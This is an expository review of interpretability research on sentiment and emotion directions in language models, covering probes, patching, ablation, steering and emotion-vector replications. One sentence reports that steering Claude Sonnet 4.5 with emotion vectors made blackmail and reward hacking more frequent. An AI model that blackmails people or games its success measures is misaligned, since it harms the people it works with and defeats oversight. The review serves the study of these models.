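Without the penalty, the unrelated component gets more than four times the weight of the informative one. Its values are so small that it barely affects the probe's predictions, but its large weight mostly determines the probe's direction. A residual stream can have thousands of such components. The penalty keeps the divisor from falling below λ/n, which is 1.25 here, so the unrelated component's weight drops almost to zero.

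Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". They fitted probes for birth year to the layer 8 residual stream at the last token of the name. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and compared the model's predicted decade with the second person's actual birth decade. The intervention loss is the average squared error in decades.

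| Llama-2-7B, birth year | Probe's squared error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe that read birth years most accurately had no useful effect when patched. Its loss was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. Ridge and DAS roughly halved the loss, but their control was still only partial. The typical error, taken as the square root of the loss, fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS.

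High variance alone did not determine the ridge direction. The largest principal component had a variance of 25,570, thousands of times that of the ridge direction, but the probe gave it little weight. The researchers also ran DAS on the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights, in case these affected the output only in combination. It found no direction among them that changed the output.

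Testing the least-squares probe on held-out prompts would have exposed the problem in Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. The same test would not have exposed the problem in the study's other model, a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. In that model, the least-squares probe's error on held-out sequences was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, but patching along the least-squares direction still had almost no effect.

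The close agreement between ridge and DAS is evidence for both, because each ridge probe was trained only to predict birth years. The researchers did use intervention results to choose λ, but only to select from about a dozen trained probes. They also argue that copying values from real prompts limits the risk of activating dormant pathways. This protects less than it seems to, because the patch in the two-dimensional example also copied a real value, and only its combination with the rest of the vector was unnatural.

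For sentiment, the inflation of quiet directions is probably a minor problem. As λ grows very large, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a two-class target are proportional to the mean difference. Mean difference is therefore the limit of strong regularization, and in the first layer of GPT-2 small the logistic regression direction nearly coincided with it. This limit need not be the best choice, since in Llama the ridge direction moved away from the DAS direction again when λ became too large. The theory also covers only numerical targets, and Emneby and colleagues leave classifiers such as logistic regression to future work.

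Their result matters more for interpreting failed interventions. If they had tried only the least-squares probe, they might have concluded that Llama doesn't use its representation of birth year. Similarly, if patching along a sentiment probe has no effect, the model may still use a sentiment direction that the probe missed.

### Damage and compensation after ablation

Ablation can make a model seem to rely on a direction more than it does. Setting the component along that direction to zero may produce a vector unlike any that the later layers received in training, so the model may perform worse for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Intervening on more layers can add to this damage. Replacing the component with its average value instead of zero reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

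An ablation can also underestimate a component's normal contribution, because other components may compensate for its removal. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components became active when another component was removed. In the name task, GPT-2 small has backup heads that behave somewhat like the main name-copying heads. Tigges and colleagues mention this self-repair as a possible reason why the mechanisms they found don't account for all of the model's performance on sentiment.

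Suppose the sentiment direction normally supplies 2 units of a logit difference of 3. Removing it should reduce the difference by 67%. If backup components restore 0.8 units, the measured loss is only 40%. If the ablation also causes 0.5 units of unrelated damage, the measured loss is 57%, and researchers can't detect either error from that figure alone.

When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8b at every layer, the logit difference fell by 71%. This result is hard to interpret. Later layers could not restore the direction, but the model could still compensate along other directions. Some of the drop could also come from damage to the model, which the random-direction control does not rule out because it probably disturbed the model much less.

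The comma experiment gives some evidence that setting the sentiment activation to zero does not in itself damage the model. Zeroing the activation at commas lowered the logit difference by about as much as replacing the whole comma vector with the average comma vector. If zero were a harmful value in itself, zeroing would probably have lowered the logit difference more than the replacement did.

### Sufficient, necessary and normally used

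A direction is sufficient for an effect if changing it alone changes the output as intended. It is necessary if the model can't produce the same output without it. The three interventions test different claims:

| Intervention | What a clear effect supports | Why there may be no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Directional patching | Changing the value to that of another text is sufficient to change the prediction | The probe fitted the direction badly, or other directions outweigh it |
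| Activation addition | A push of the chosen size is sufficient | The push was too small |
| Directional ablation | The prediction needs the direction to keep its usual value | Other components compensate or already hold the same information |

Sufficiency can be surprisingly easy to achieve. Makelov and colleagues used DAS directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to change the model's answers on 40 pairs of facts, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the directions, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also proved that such a patch has an equivalent edit to the MLP's weights. This offers an explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that editing a fact in a model's weights can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store it.

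The mixed directions that mislead patching can also mislead directional ablation, because ablation is the same operation with the patched value set to zero. Ablation can therefore wrongly suggest that a direction is necessary, just as patching can wrongly suggest that it is sufficient. In the two-dimensional example, removing the component along v turns (2, 0) into (1, −1). This again moves the coordinate that later layers read from 0 to a negative value, so the model seems to need a direction it never used. Removing both coordinates separately would reveal the mistake, because it gives (0, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

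The film-review experiment ablated sentiment directions found with DAS. Repeating it with mean-difference directions would give the same protection as in the patching experiments. Without that repeat, the evidence that sentiment predictions need the direction is less secure than the evidence that changing the direction is enough to change them.

Causal abstraction, the framework behind DAS, defines more exactly what a successful patch shows. A researcher proposes a simple causal model, for example that a text determines a sentiment and the sentiment determines the next word. They match the sentiment variable to a direction and count how often patches along it give the result the causal model predicts. Wu and colleagues write that a score of 100% makes the causal model a faithful explanation under the interventions tested. They report about 85% in a study of how the language model Alpaca solves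 a simple reasoning task, even in demanding tests on new kinds of input. The nearest equivalent for sentiment is the rate of logit flips, which for DAS was 100% on the templates but only 53.5% on film reviews, so the causal model with a single sentiment variable was right only about half of the time on real text.

Even a perfect score would not show that a direction is the only correct one. In the network with three hidden values, patching along the third value and patching along the mixture of the other two both give the predicted output every time. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x as x − x + x, where either positive term can count as the copy of the input. In different coordinates, the mixture becomes the direction that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their small network. For GPT-2 small, they object that such coordinates would have to combine the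 MLP with other components, which they consider separate units of the model.

Choosing between directions that score equally well therefore requires evidence about which components write to them and which read from them. Makelov and colleagues provided such evidence for name order by showing that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to their residual-stream direction. For sentiment, the closest equivalent is the nine-head circuit in GPT-2 small, where patching along the sentiment direction alone reproduced 73% of the effect of patching the full activations. That result covers one model and one sentence template, and no comparable analysis of the heads exists for the film reviews, where the direction's effects were most persuasive.

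## Directions built from emotion stories and emotion labels

Most of the directions discussed so far came from words or reviews that researchers chose for being positive or negative. Researchers have also found a similar axis in stories about particular emotions, such as fear or pride, without labelling the emotions as pleasant or unpleasant. If such an axis also separates good reviews from bad ones, and shifting activations along it changes how the model classifies them, the sentiment direction is unlikely to be an artefact of the adjectives in film reviews.

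### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Much of this work starts from *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), the Anthropic team obtained its emotion vectors from short stories that Claude wrote about 171 emotions. There were 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all, and they were meant to convey the emotion without naming it.

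The researchers ran the stories through the model, recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and averaged it over each story from the 50th token onward. The vector for emotion e is

vₑ = mₑ − m,

where mₑ is the average over the stories about e and m is the average over all 171 emotions. Every emotion has stories on the same topics, so differences in subject matter largely cancel out. The researchers also found the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most, and removed these from the emotion vectors.

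They then used PCA to find the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first component accounted for about 27% of the variance and the second for about 14%. Across the 45 emotions with published human ratings, the first had a correlation of 0.81 with pleasantness (valence), and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, which is how agitated or calm an emotion is. PCA did not use the ratings, but its results depended on the choice of emotions, since a list of only unpleasant ones could not have produced a valence axis.

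According to the summary of the original findings in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), steering with the vectors also changed the model's preferences and made blackmail and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) more frequent. These effects go well beyond the choice of positive or negative words, but they came from the vectors for emotion concepts, so they do not directly test the valence component.

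### Replications in open models

Hollowell repeated the analysis on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant, using newly generated stories and a layer chosen in advance. The first component explained almost the same share of the variance (26.7%), and its correlation with pleasantness was 0.72. With only 45 emotions, the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.54 to 0.85), so the difference from Claude's correlation could be due to chance.

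Van der Ben and colleagues used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and only nine stories per emotion. They found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. Those are the best values from dozens of layers and two sets of stories, so they do not show a closer match than Hollowell's single value.

The correlation also varied a lot with depth. In Gemma-4-E4B it peaked at layer 16, but with one set of stories it was near zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed between those layers, so the valence information was probably still present. PCA ranks components by variance, and some other difference between emotions may have come to explain more variance than valence did. In Apertus-8B, valence directions built from the model's own stories at different layers had cosine similarities of at most 0.49 in magnitude. An axis found at one layer may therefore not track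 valence well at another.

Hollowell also tested how much of the axis comes from vocabulary alone by averaging the input embeddings of the story words, without running any layer of the network. The first component of those averages correlated with pleasantness at 0.48. The stories avoid naming the emotion, but a story about joy presumably still contains many pleasant words. A direction derived from stories, like one derived from adjectives, may therefore partly reflect individual words.

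Both replications confirm the geometry, but neither intervened on the models, so they don't show that the models use it. *Emotions Where Art Thou*, a 2026 conference paper, provides more evidence of transfer. It derives a low-dimensional emotion space from sentences rewritten to express different emotions, and reports that the space generalises to eight existing datasets in five languages. It also reports steering within that space, but with a trained module, which, like DAS, may to some extent find whatever changes the output.

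### An axis from nine averages

*Nine Emotion Centroids*, a preprint by Yousef Radwan, applies a smaller version of the method directly to sentiment classification. It uses about 50 short stories for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. Radwan recorded the vector at the last token of each story and averaged the vectors within each category. The axis is the first principal component of the nine averages.

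Four of the emotions are pleasant and four are unpleasant, so valence is a likely candidate for the largest difference among the nine points. The method does not guarantee this. When Radwan applied it to brain recordings of people watching emotional videos, joy and fear were at the same end of the axis, and the axis's AUROC for distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant emotions was 0.512, close to chance.

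In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the axis reached an AUROC of 0.772 on SST-2, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled reviews. Guessing gives 0.5, so the axis achieved 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing (0.272 out of 0.328). Radwan describes the result as 93% of supervised performance, but that figure doesn't subtract the 0.5 baseline.

The supervised probe also seems surprisingly weak. For the ablation experiment, Radwan trained another classifier on only 2,000 reviews at the same layer of the same model, and it was right 87.96% of the time. Khan and colleagues trained a probe on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B that had an AUROC of 0.959 on SST-2. If a good probe on Llama scored about 0.96, the axis would capture only 59% of that probe's advantage over guessing.

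The amount of text mattered too. Using just the names of the emotions gave no useful axis:

| Texts per category | 1 (the name only) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on SST-2 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.694 | 0.731 | 0.772 |

Radwan writes that the gains level off by about 50 texts, but the last step still added 0.041, so more stories might have improved the axis further.

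The paper calls the axis "label-free" and counts only 18 pieces of supervision, the nine category names and nine writing prompts. This undercounts the labels, because Radwan checked that each of the roughly 450 stories fitted its category, which effectively gave every story an emotion label. Radwan also used sentiment labels to choose the layer, picking the one with the best AUROC on SST-2. That choice could decide the result, since in Qwen3-8B the axis scored 0.787 at layer 31 but was at chance in the middle of the network.

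Radwan also built separate axes for images, sounds and brain recordings, using valence labels for the brain recordings, and reports that a classifier trained on the text scores worked on all three. However, this classifier has only a slope and an intercept, so it keeps the scores in the same order as long as the slope is positive. AUROC depends only on that order. The result for images therefore had to be the same whether the classifier was trained on text, sound or brain recordings, and it was 0.961 in each case. The test measures how well each axis works in its own medium, not whether anything transfers between them. Radwan limits the method to graded properties like valence because it failed on categories such as kinds of object.

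### Removing and adding Radwan's axis

To test whether the axis matters causally, Radwan removed it from every token at every layer, then did the same with three random directions in each model. The last column gives the average loss over the three random directions.

| Accuracy on SST-2 (%) | Before | After removing the axis | Loss | Loss for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96 | 82.45 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
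| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40 | 68.58 | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61 | 50.46 | 37.2 | 0.08 |

These losses are in the accuracy of a classifier, not of the models' own answers. Radwan trained the classifier on the unaltered activations and then applied it, without retraining, to the altered ones. If the classifier gives any weight to the axis, removing the axis will change its scores even if the language model never uses the axis, so the losses are not strong evidence that the model uses it.

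A fixed classifier can fail completely while the information it needs is still present. Suppose it calls a review positive if 2s + t − 20 is above zero, where s is the value along the axis and t is another feature that reflects sentiment.

| | Positive review (s = 11, t = 1) | Negative review (s = 9, t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3 | −3 |
| s set to zero | −19 | −21 |
| s set to its average, 10 | 1 | −1 |

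Setting s to zero makes the classifier call both reviews negative, although t still separates them. This may have happened in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy fell to 50.46%, about the same as giving every review the same answer. Training a new classifier after the removal, or replacing s with its average, would show how much sentiment information was left. An even better test would be to ask the model for its own judgement.

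Inconsistent layer numbers add to the doubt about Qwen3-8B. The probing result comes from layer 31 and the ablation from layer 23, but the paper places both at 86% of the model's depth. It does not report how well sentiment can be read from the layer 23 axis.

Three random directions are also too few to support the paper's statistics, which place the Qwen3-8B result 196 standard deviations above the random ones. A standard deviation estimated from three values is very uncertain. If the emotion axis were no different from a random direction, it would still have the largest effect of the four a quarter of the time. The effects of random directions can also vary a lot. For Qwen3-1.7B, they caused an average loss of 0.88 points, with a standard deviation of 1.24.

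Radwan then added multiples of the axis, from −2 to +2, while eight models generated text. The rank correlation between the multiple and the sentiment of the text was between 0.32 and 0.45 in the four Llama and Mistral models. It was no more than about 0.02 in the other four, which were Qwen, Gemma or Qwen-derived models. Radwan concludes that Qwen and Gemma models can be probed for valence but not steered with it.

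That conclusion may be due to the size of the added vectors. The paper does not report how large its multiples are relative to the length of the activations they change, which varies widely. Hollowell measured an average length of about 19,400 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. Adding a vector of length 2 there would change the activations by about 0.01% of their length.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) computed the mean difference between passages depicting four pleasant states, such as relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread, with 56 passages for each state. They then removed the ten directions along which neutral passages varied most. They scaled the push along the resulting direction to each model's activations. For each of seven models, including three Qwen models and one Gemma model, they chose the strongest push that left the text coherent and noticeably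 changed its tone. They could steer models from both the Qwen and Gemma families.

Berg and Kaiser's main experiment tested whether the direction affects something other than the choice of words. An unsteered model wrote passages about two "zones" with meaningless names, such as Zone K7. They then had it process the same conversation again, adding the direction only at the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the model which zone it would continue in. The text was the same in every condition. The only difference was in what the model had stored for the earlier tokens, including the value vectors that attention heads read.

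In five of the seven models, a positive push made the treated zone more attractive and a negative push made it less attractive, in proportion to the strength of the push. Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B, and it was nearly absent in a base model. It was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. The models seem to store the valence as a property of the zone, much as Pythia-2.8b stored a character's feelings at a comma. Like other steering results, these don't show whether the models rely on the direction when processing ordinary text.

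In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated text that a model generated while being steered towards joy or anger. They agreed completely on which texts were positive and which were negative. But the joyful texts averaged 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, while the angry ones averaged only 2.43 and contained a great deal of profanity. Steering towards anger evidently changed more than the sentiment of the text.

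### Emotion labels and the sentiment direction

Khan and colleagues compared emotion directions with a supervised sentiment direction in their two Qwen2.5 models. They used 7,417 texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by people for emotion. For each of eight emotions (joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust), they averaged the vectors of the texts with that label and subtracted the mean of the other seven averages. The eight resulting directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. Subtracting the average of the four unpleasant directions from the average of the four pleasant ones gives a valence direction.

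The researchers chose the layer by how well the directions recognised emotions in two datasets, without looking at sentiment labels or accuracy. This avoids the problem with Radwan's choice of layer, although they had to specify which emotions were pleasant.

The valence direction initially had little in common with the mean difference between positive and negative reviews or tweets, with cosine similarities from 0.041 to 0.232. In each model, one direction accounted for over 99% of the variance among neutral texts, and the emotion directions had a large component along it. After Khan and colleagues removed that component, the cosine similarities rose to between 0.551 and 0.717. The table compares the effects of adding the two versions of the valence direction, at 5% of each vector's length, with the earlier results for the supervised direction.

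| Change in log-probability margin | Valence direction, original | Valence direction, cleaned | Supervised sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 0.5B | 0.101 | 0.799 | 1.185 |
| SST-2, 3B | 0.342 | 1.208 | 2.326 |
| Tweets, 0.5B | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.398 |
| Tweets, 3B | 0.276 | 1.214 | 1.305 |

The original valence direction had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions in every setting, while the cleaned direction had more effect than all 50. On tweets, the cleaned direction changed the model's answers almost as much as a direction fitted to the sentiment labels of tweets. On film reviews, it had 52% to 67% of the supervised direction's effect.

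This is one of the few results that combine transfer with a causal test. The valence direction came from emotion labels on Reddit comments, and it changed the model's own sentiment judgements of tweets and film reviews. The effects on tweets may be nearly equal because tweets resemble Reddit comments more than film reviews do.

The classifiers that Khan and colleagues transferred to Amazon reviews give less information about the direction, because they also used the model's own answer. When they were trained and tested on tweets, adding the emotion projections raised accuracy by 6.26 points in the smaller model and 1.55 in the larger one, but little of this gain carried over to the Amazon reviews. The classifiers' weights may have suited tweets better than product reviews, even if the directions transferred well.

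### Matching the size of the disturbance

Radwan describes the random directions in the ablation test as equal in size to the emotion axis, meaning only that the axis and the random directions all have length 1. Removing a random direction can still change the activations much less than removing the emotion axis. Khan and colleagues asked whether the emotion directions would still matter more than random ones if removing either disturbed the model equally.

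They removed the seven-dimensional space spanned by the emotion directions at one layer from the tokens of the text being classified. They then used the model's own choice between "positive" and "negative", rather than a separate classifier as in Radwan's experiment. Full removal lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing random seven-dimensional spaces lowered accuracy by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

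To measure the disturbance, Khan and colleagues divided the squared length of the change by the squared length of the original vector and averaged this over the tokens. They call the result energy. They then removed only part of the emotion component,

h → h − βPh,

where Ph is the part of h that lies in the emotion space and β is between 0 and 1. The energy is proportional to β², so for each text they could choose β to give the same energy as the full removal of a random space. In the table, the values of β are estimates from the average energies, since the exact value differed from text to text.

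| Tweets | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, full removal of emotion space | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Energy, full removal of random space | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Approximate β needed to match | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy lost, full emotion removal | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Accuracy lost, matched emotion removal | 3.17 points | 1.56 points |
| Accuracy lost, random removal | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
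| Excess over random removal | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

In the smaller model, removing part of the emotion space still did about four times as much damage as removing a random space of equal energy, and in the larger model it did more than three times as much. The size of the disturbance alone therefore does not explain the effect.

The matched removal left about 59% of the emotion component in place in the smaller model and 79% in the larger one, so the small excess does not show that the emotion space contributes only one or two points of accuracy. If the damage grew in proportion to β, the expected losses would be about 3.8 and 2.0 points, not far above the 3.17 and 1.56 that Khan and colleagues found. The weaker intervention alone could explain the smaller loss.

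Matching energy also penalises useful directions. If a model represents sentiment along some direction, positive and negative texts should differ along it, and this variation is part of why removing the direction causes a large disturbance. Scaling the removal down to match that of a random direction leaves much of the sentiment signal intact.

Another way to match the disturbance would be to remove the emotion space completely and enlarge the random space. The random space would need about 42 of the smaller model's 896 dimensions and 166 of the larger model's 2,048. Its directions would still mostly carry little information. Khan and colleagues suggest controls that follow the variation in real data, which would be a harder test.

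The evidence is also less certain on film reviews. Full removal lowered accuracy by 1.50 points in the smaller model and 4.17 in the larger one. In the matched comparison, the excess losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, or about four and three reviews out of 600. Khan and colleagues made eight comparisons, covering both models, both datasets, and emotion spaces with and without the cleaning. They raised the p-values to allow for the number of comparisons (the Holm correction). All four tweet results remained below the usual threshold of 0.05, though only narrowly in the larger model, and none of the four film-review results did.

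The lack of a significant result on film reviews is weak evidence about whether the emotion space matters for them. Removing the whole component had a modest effect, so the effect of removing a fraction of it would be hard to detect with 600 reviews. The full and matched experiments also used different reviews, on which the unaltered larger model scored 91.00% and 81.67% respectively. The researchers used the same prompt and scoring for both and could not attribute the gap to the choice of 600 reviews.

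Removing the emotion space also removes a large part of the sentiment directions, so even the significant results on tweets do not show that emotion, as distinct from sentiment, drives the classification. The emotion space contained between 40.5% and 66.9% of the squared length of the supervised sentiment directions, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces. Testing whether the remaining emotion directions contribute anything would require removing them while leaving the sentiment direction untouched.

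## What one sentiment direction leaves out

Changing a single direction can reverse a model's judgement of a review, but positive and negative texts also differ along many other directions. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that less than a third of the difference between their positive and negative texts lay along one sentiment direction.

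### The same events with good and bad outcomes

Du and colleagues had GPT-4o invent neutral events and give each a good and a bad outcome. In one, a restaurant changes a reservation time and tells its guests either clearly or poorly. GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). After filtering, the researchers kept 221 of the 300 events, which gave them 3,536 texts of one or two sentences each. A human annotator checked 80 pairs of texts and found that all of them had the intended event, sentiment, and tone or audience.

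For every event and version, the researchers subtracted the negative text's vector from the positive one's:

Δ = h(positive) − h(negative).

They did this at every layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Gemma). The vector h was either the average of all the token vectors or the last token's vector. They added up the differences from 155 events and scaled the sum to length 1 to get the shared direction, which is therefore a mean-difference direction. They tested it on 33 other events.

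In the table, alignment is the cosine between the shared direction and the average difference over the test events, first for the tone versions and then for the audience versions. The share is the fraction of an individual difference's squared length that lies along the shared direction. The remaining length is the length of that difference after removing the shared direction, as a fraction of its original length. All values are medians.

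| | Alignment (tone, audience) | Share | Remaining length | Share + remaining length² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all tokens | 0.962, 0.969 | 0.188 | 0.899 | 0.996 |
| Mistral, all tokens | 0.965, 0.966 | 0.180 | 0.904 | 0.997 |
| Gemma, all tokens | 0.968, 0.963 | 0.172 | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Llama, last token | 0.957, 0.966 | 0.244 | 0.868 | 0.997 |
| Mistral, last token | 0.953, 0.960 | 0.192 | 0.898 | 0.998 |
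| Gemma, last token | 0.975, 0.975 | 0.301 | 0.833 | 0.995 |

The share and the squared remaining length of any one difference add up to exactly 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. The medians come within 0.005 of this sum, so the two columns describe the same result. A share of 17% to 30% is large for one direction among thousands, but it leaves most of each difference unexplained. A random direction would hold about 0.02% to 0.03% on average.

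### Why the averages agree when the individual differences do not

An alignment above 0.95 is compatible with a share below a third because averaging cancels out the components that vary from pair to pair. For example, the four differences (1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) average to (1, 0, 0), which lies exactly along the first axis. Yet each difference has a squared length of 5, of which the first axis accounts for only 1, or 20%. Removing the first-axis component leaves 2/√5, or 0.894, of each difference's length, close to the values in the table.

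In real data they cancel only approximately. Suppose that every difference has a common part of length 1 and an individual part of length 2, and that the individual parts point in unrelated directions. In an average of n differences, the individual parts shrink to a squared length of about 4/n, so the cosine between the average and the common part is about

1 / √(1 + 4/n).

| Differences averaged | 1 | 10 | 33 | 132 |
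|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the common part | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The test set has 33 events, each written in four tones, which gives 132 differences. The four versions of an event have much in common, so together they probably count as between one and four independent differences. The formula then predicts an alignment between 0.94 and 0.99. Du and colleagues measured 0.953 to 0.975, which is about what one would expect if a single direction held a fifth of each difference.

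High alignment therefore shows that the average is stable, but it provides little information about individual texts. The same caution applies to the agreement between the five fitting methods in GPT-2 small, because each method's direction also summarised dozens of words.

### Whether the remainder is only wording

One objection is that most of the remainder has nothing to do with sentiment. Two texts with opposite outcomes have to use different words. If the guests have to wait in the bad version and arrive on time in the good one, the difference includes waiting and punctuality as well as bad and good. On this view, the direction accounts for 17% to 30% of the whole difference between two texts, but could account for a much larger share of the difference in sentiment.

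A useful baseline would be the distance between two wordings of the same event with the same outcome, tone and audience. If that distance were nearly as large as the remainder, little would be left to explain. Du and colleagues instead ran three kinds of test to see whether the remainder has a consistent structure.

They first checked whether they could identify a text's tone or audience from the remainder. They averaged the remainders for each tone over the training events, then assigned each test remainder to the nearest average. For comparison, they repeatedly shuffled the tone labels within each event, leaving the texts unchanged. Accuracy with the true labels exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and by 5 to 33 for audience.

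This is more surprising than it sounds, because both texts in a pair have the same tone. If a model simply added up an event e, a tone t and a sentiment ±b, the tone would cancel:

(e + t + b) − (e + t − b) = 2b.

Tone can be read from the remainder only if it changes how positive and negative texts differ. The structure is also fairly consistent across events. In the last-token vectors, the researchers estimated directions for individual tones and audiences from training events, and these directions reappeared in the test events in 183 of 184 combinations of layer, model and type of version.

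The shuffling test rules out random variation in wording, but not systematic variation. A formal complaint in the dataset says that a change "was inadequately communicated", while a casual one mentions "a confusing message". Formal and casual writers use different words for praise and blame, and this alone could make the difference vectors depend on tone. Du and colleagues also don't report how much of the remainder tone and audience account for. It may be only a small part, since a classifier can detect a pattern that small.

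In the second test, the researchers erased from the remainders the three dimensions that best separated the four tones, or the three that best separated the four audiences. This reduced their measures of tone and audience structure to between 46% and 64% of the original values. Erasing three random dimensions had no measurable effect, and erasing dimensions found with shuffled labels left at least 97% of the original values. Erasing the tone dimensions affected tone much more than audience, and erasing the audience dimensions did the reverse. Because the researchers edited stored difference vectors rather than a running model, the test locates the information about tone and audience but doesn't show that the model uses it.

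The third test did intervene on a model. Du and colleagues prompted Llama to write a sentence in one tone about an event with a given outcome, and added a direction for another tone at layer 20. GPT-4o compared the result with sentences written under four control conditions: no intervention, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. It judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 93.6% of the same pairs. The steered sentence kept the requested outcome in 150 of 152 cases (98.7%).

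These are clear results about tone, but the added direction was not part of the sentiment remainder. The researchers found it by averaging over positive and negative texts and comparing each tone with the mean of all four. This is the term t in the sum above, and it cancels when one text is subtracted from the other. They then removed any component along the sentiment direction. Steering would therefore work just as well in a model that kept tone and sentiment completely separate.

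Keeping the outcome was not very demanding either, because the prompt included it, with an instruction not to change it. The push was strong, with a length 50 times the root mean square of the vector's entries. For Llama's 4,096 entries, that is 78% of the vector's length, whereas the strongest push Khan and colleagues used for sentiment was 5%.

The study shows that one direction is a poor summary of how a particular positive text differs from its negative counterpart. It leaves open whether the rest of the difference matters for sentiment judgements, because none of its tests measured such judgements. A direct test would patch only the remainder from a negative text into a positive one and check whether the model's sentiment judgement changes. The remainder's squared length is a poor guide to the result, since later layers may be unaffected by long components and depend on short ones. In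 the film-template circuit of GPT-2 small, for example, patching the sentiment direction alone produced 73% of the effect of patching everything.

### One direction or an average of several

Tigges and colleagues could not tell whether their sentiment direction was universal or only the main component shared by separate directions for different tasks. They suspected that the direction could be split into more specific ones.

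Suppose a model has separate directions for the quality of films, the moods of characters and the service in restaurants, and that any two of them have a cosine of 0.6. The average of the three then has a cosine of

√((1 + 2 × 0.6) / 3) = 0.86

with each. It would separate positive from negative text in all three settings, and patching along it would change predictions in all three, although the model has no general sentiment variable. Success on several datasets therefore can't distinguish one shared direction from a family of similar ones.

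The assumed cosine is realistic. Khan and colleagues compared their cleaned valence direction, derived from Reddit comments, with directions fitted to film reviews and tweets, and found cosines between 0.551 and 0.717. Noise in the fitting also lowers these cosines, so they do not prove that the underlying directions differ. Lyngbaek and colleagues found only small losses when they moved a direction between corpora, which suggests that any differences matter little for reading sentiment, at least in their embedding model.

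The experiments with extra DAS dimensions don't show whether there is only one sentiment variable either, because the training sentences were all about films. A better test would be to fit one direction for each kind of judgement and patch every direction on every task. If there is only one sentiment variable, a direction fitted to restaurant reviews should work on character moods about as well as one fitted to moods, given enough training data for both.

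### One axis or two directions

A sentiment direction runs from negative to positive, as if the two were opposites on one scale. A model could instead have one direction for positive content and another for negative content, and the sentiment direction would be the difference between them. Tigges and colleagues argue that these descriptions are not really distinct. They report a further direction that marks emotionally charged words of either kind. Call it x, and call the sentiment direction y. Then

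p = x + y and n = x − y

are a positive and a negative direction. Starting from p and n, one recovers x as half their sum and y as half their difference.

If a text contains an amount P of positive content and an amount N of negative content, its vector in this plane is

P·p + N·n = (P + N)·x + (P − N)·y.

The same vector can be described by its positive content (p) and negative content (n), or by its total sentiment (p + n) and net sentiment (p − n). Measuring the vector alone cannot show which description is right. The choice would matter only if some part of the model wrote or read p without n, for instance if separate attention heads handled praise and complaint.

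Both descriptions need two numbers, however, and the sentiment activation supplies only one. The table shows some made-up cases.

| Text | P | N | Net sentiment, P − N | Total charge, P + N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual notice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly mixed review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strongly mixed review | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Enthusiastic review | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Scathing review | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

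The first three texts have the same value along y. This also affects how to interpret ablation. If x and y are at right angles, removing y from the enthusiastic review's representation leaves 4x, which equals 2p + 2n. The later layers would then receive a representation like that of a mixed review rather than a neutral one.

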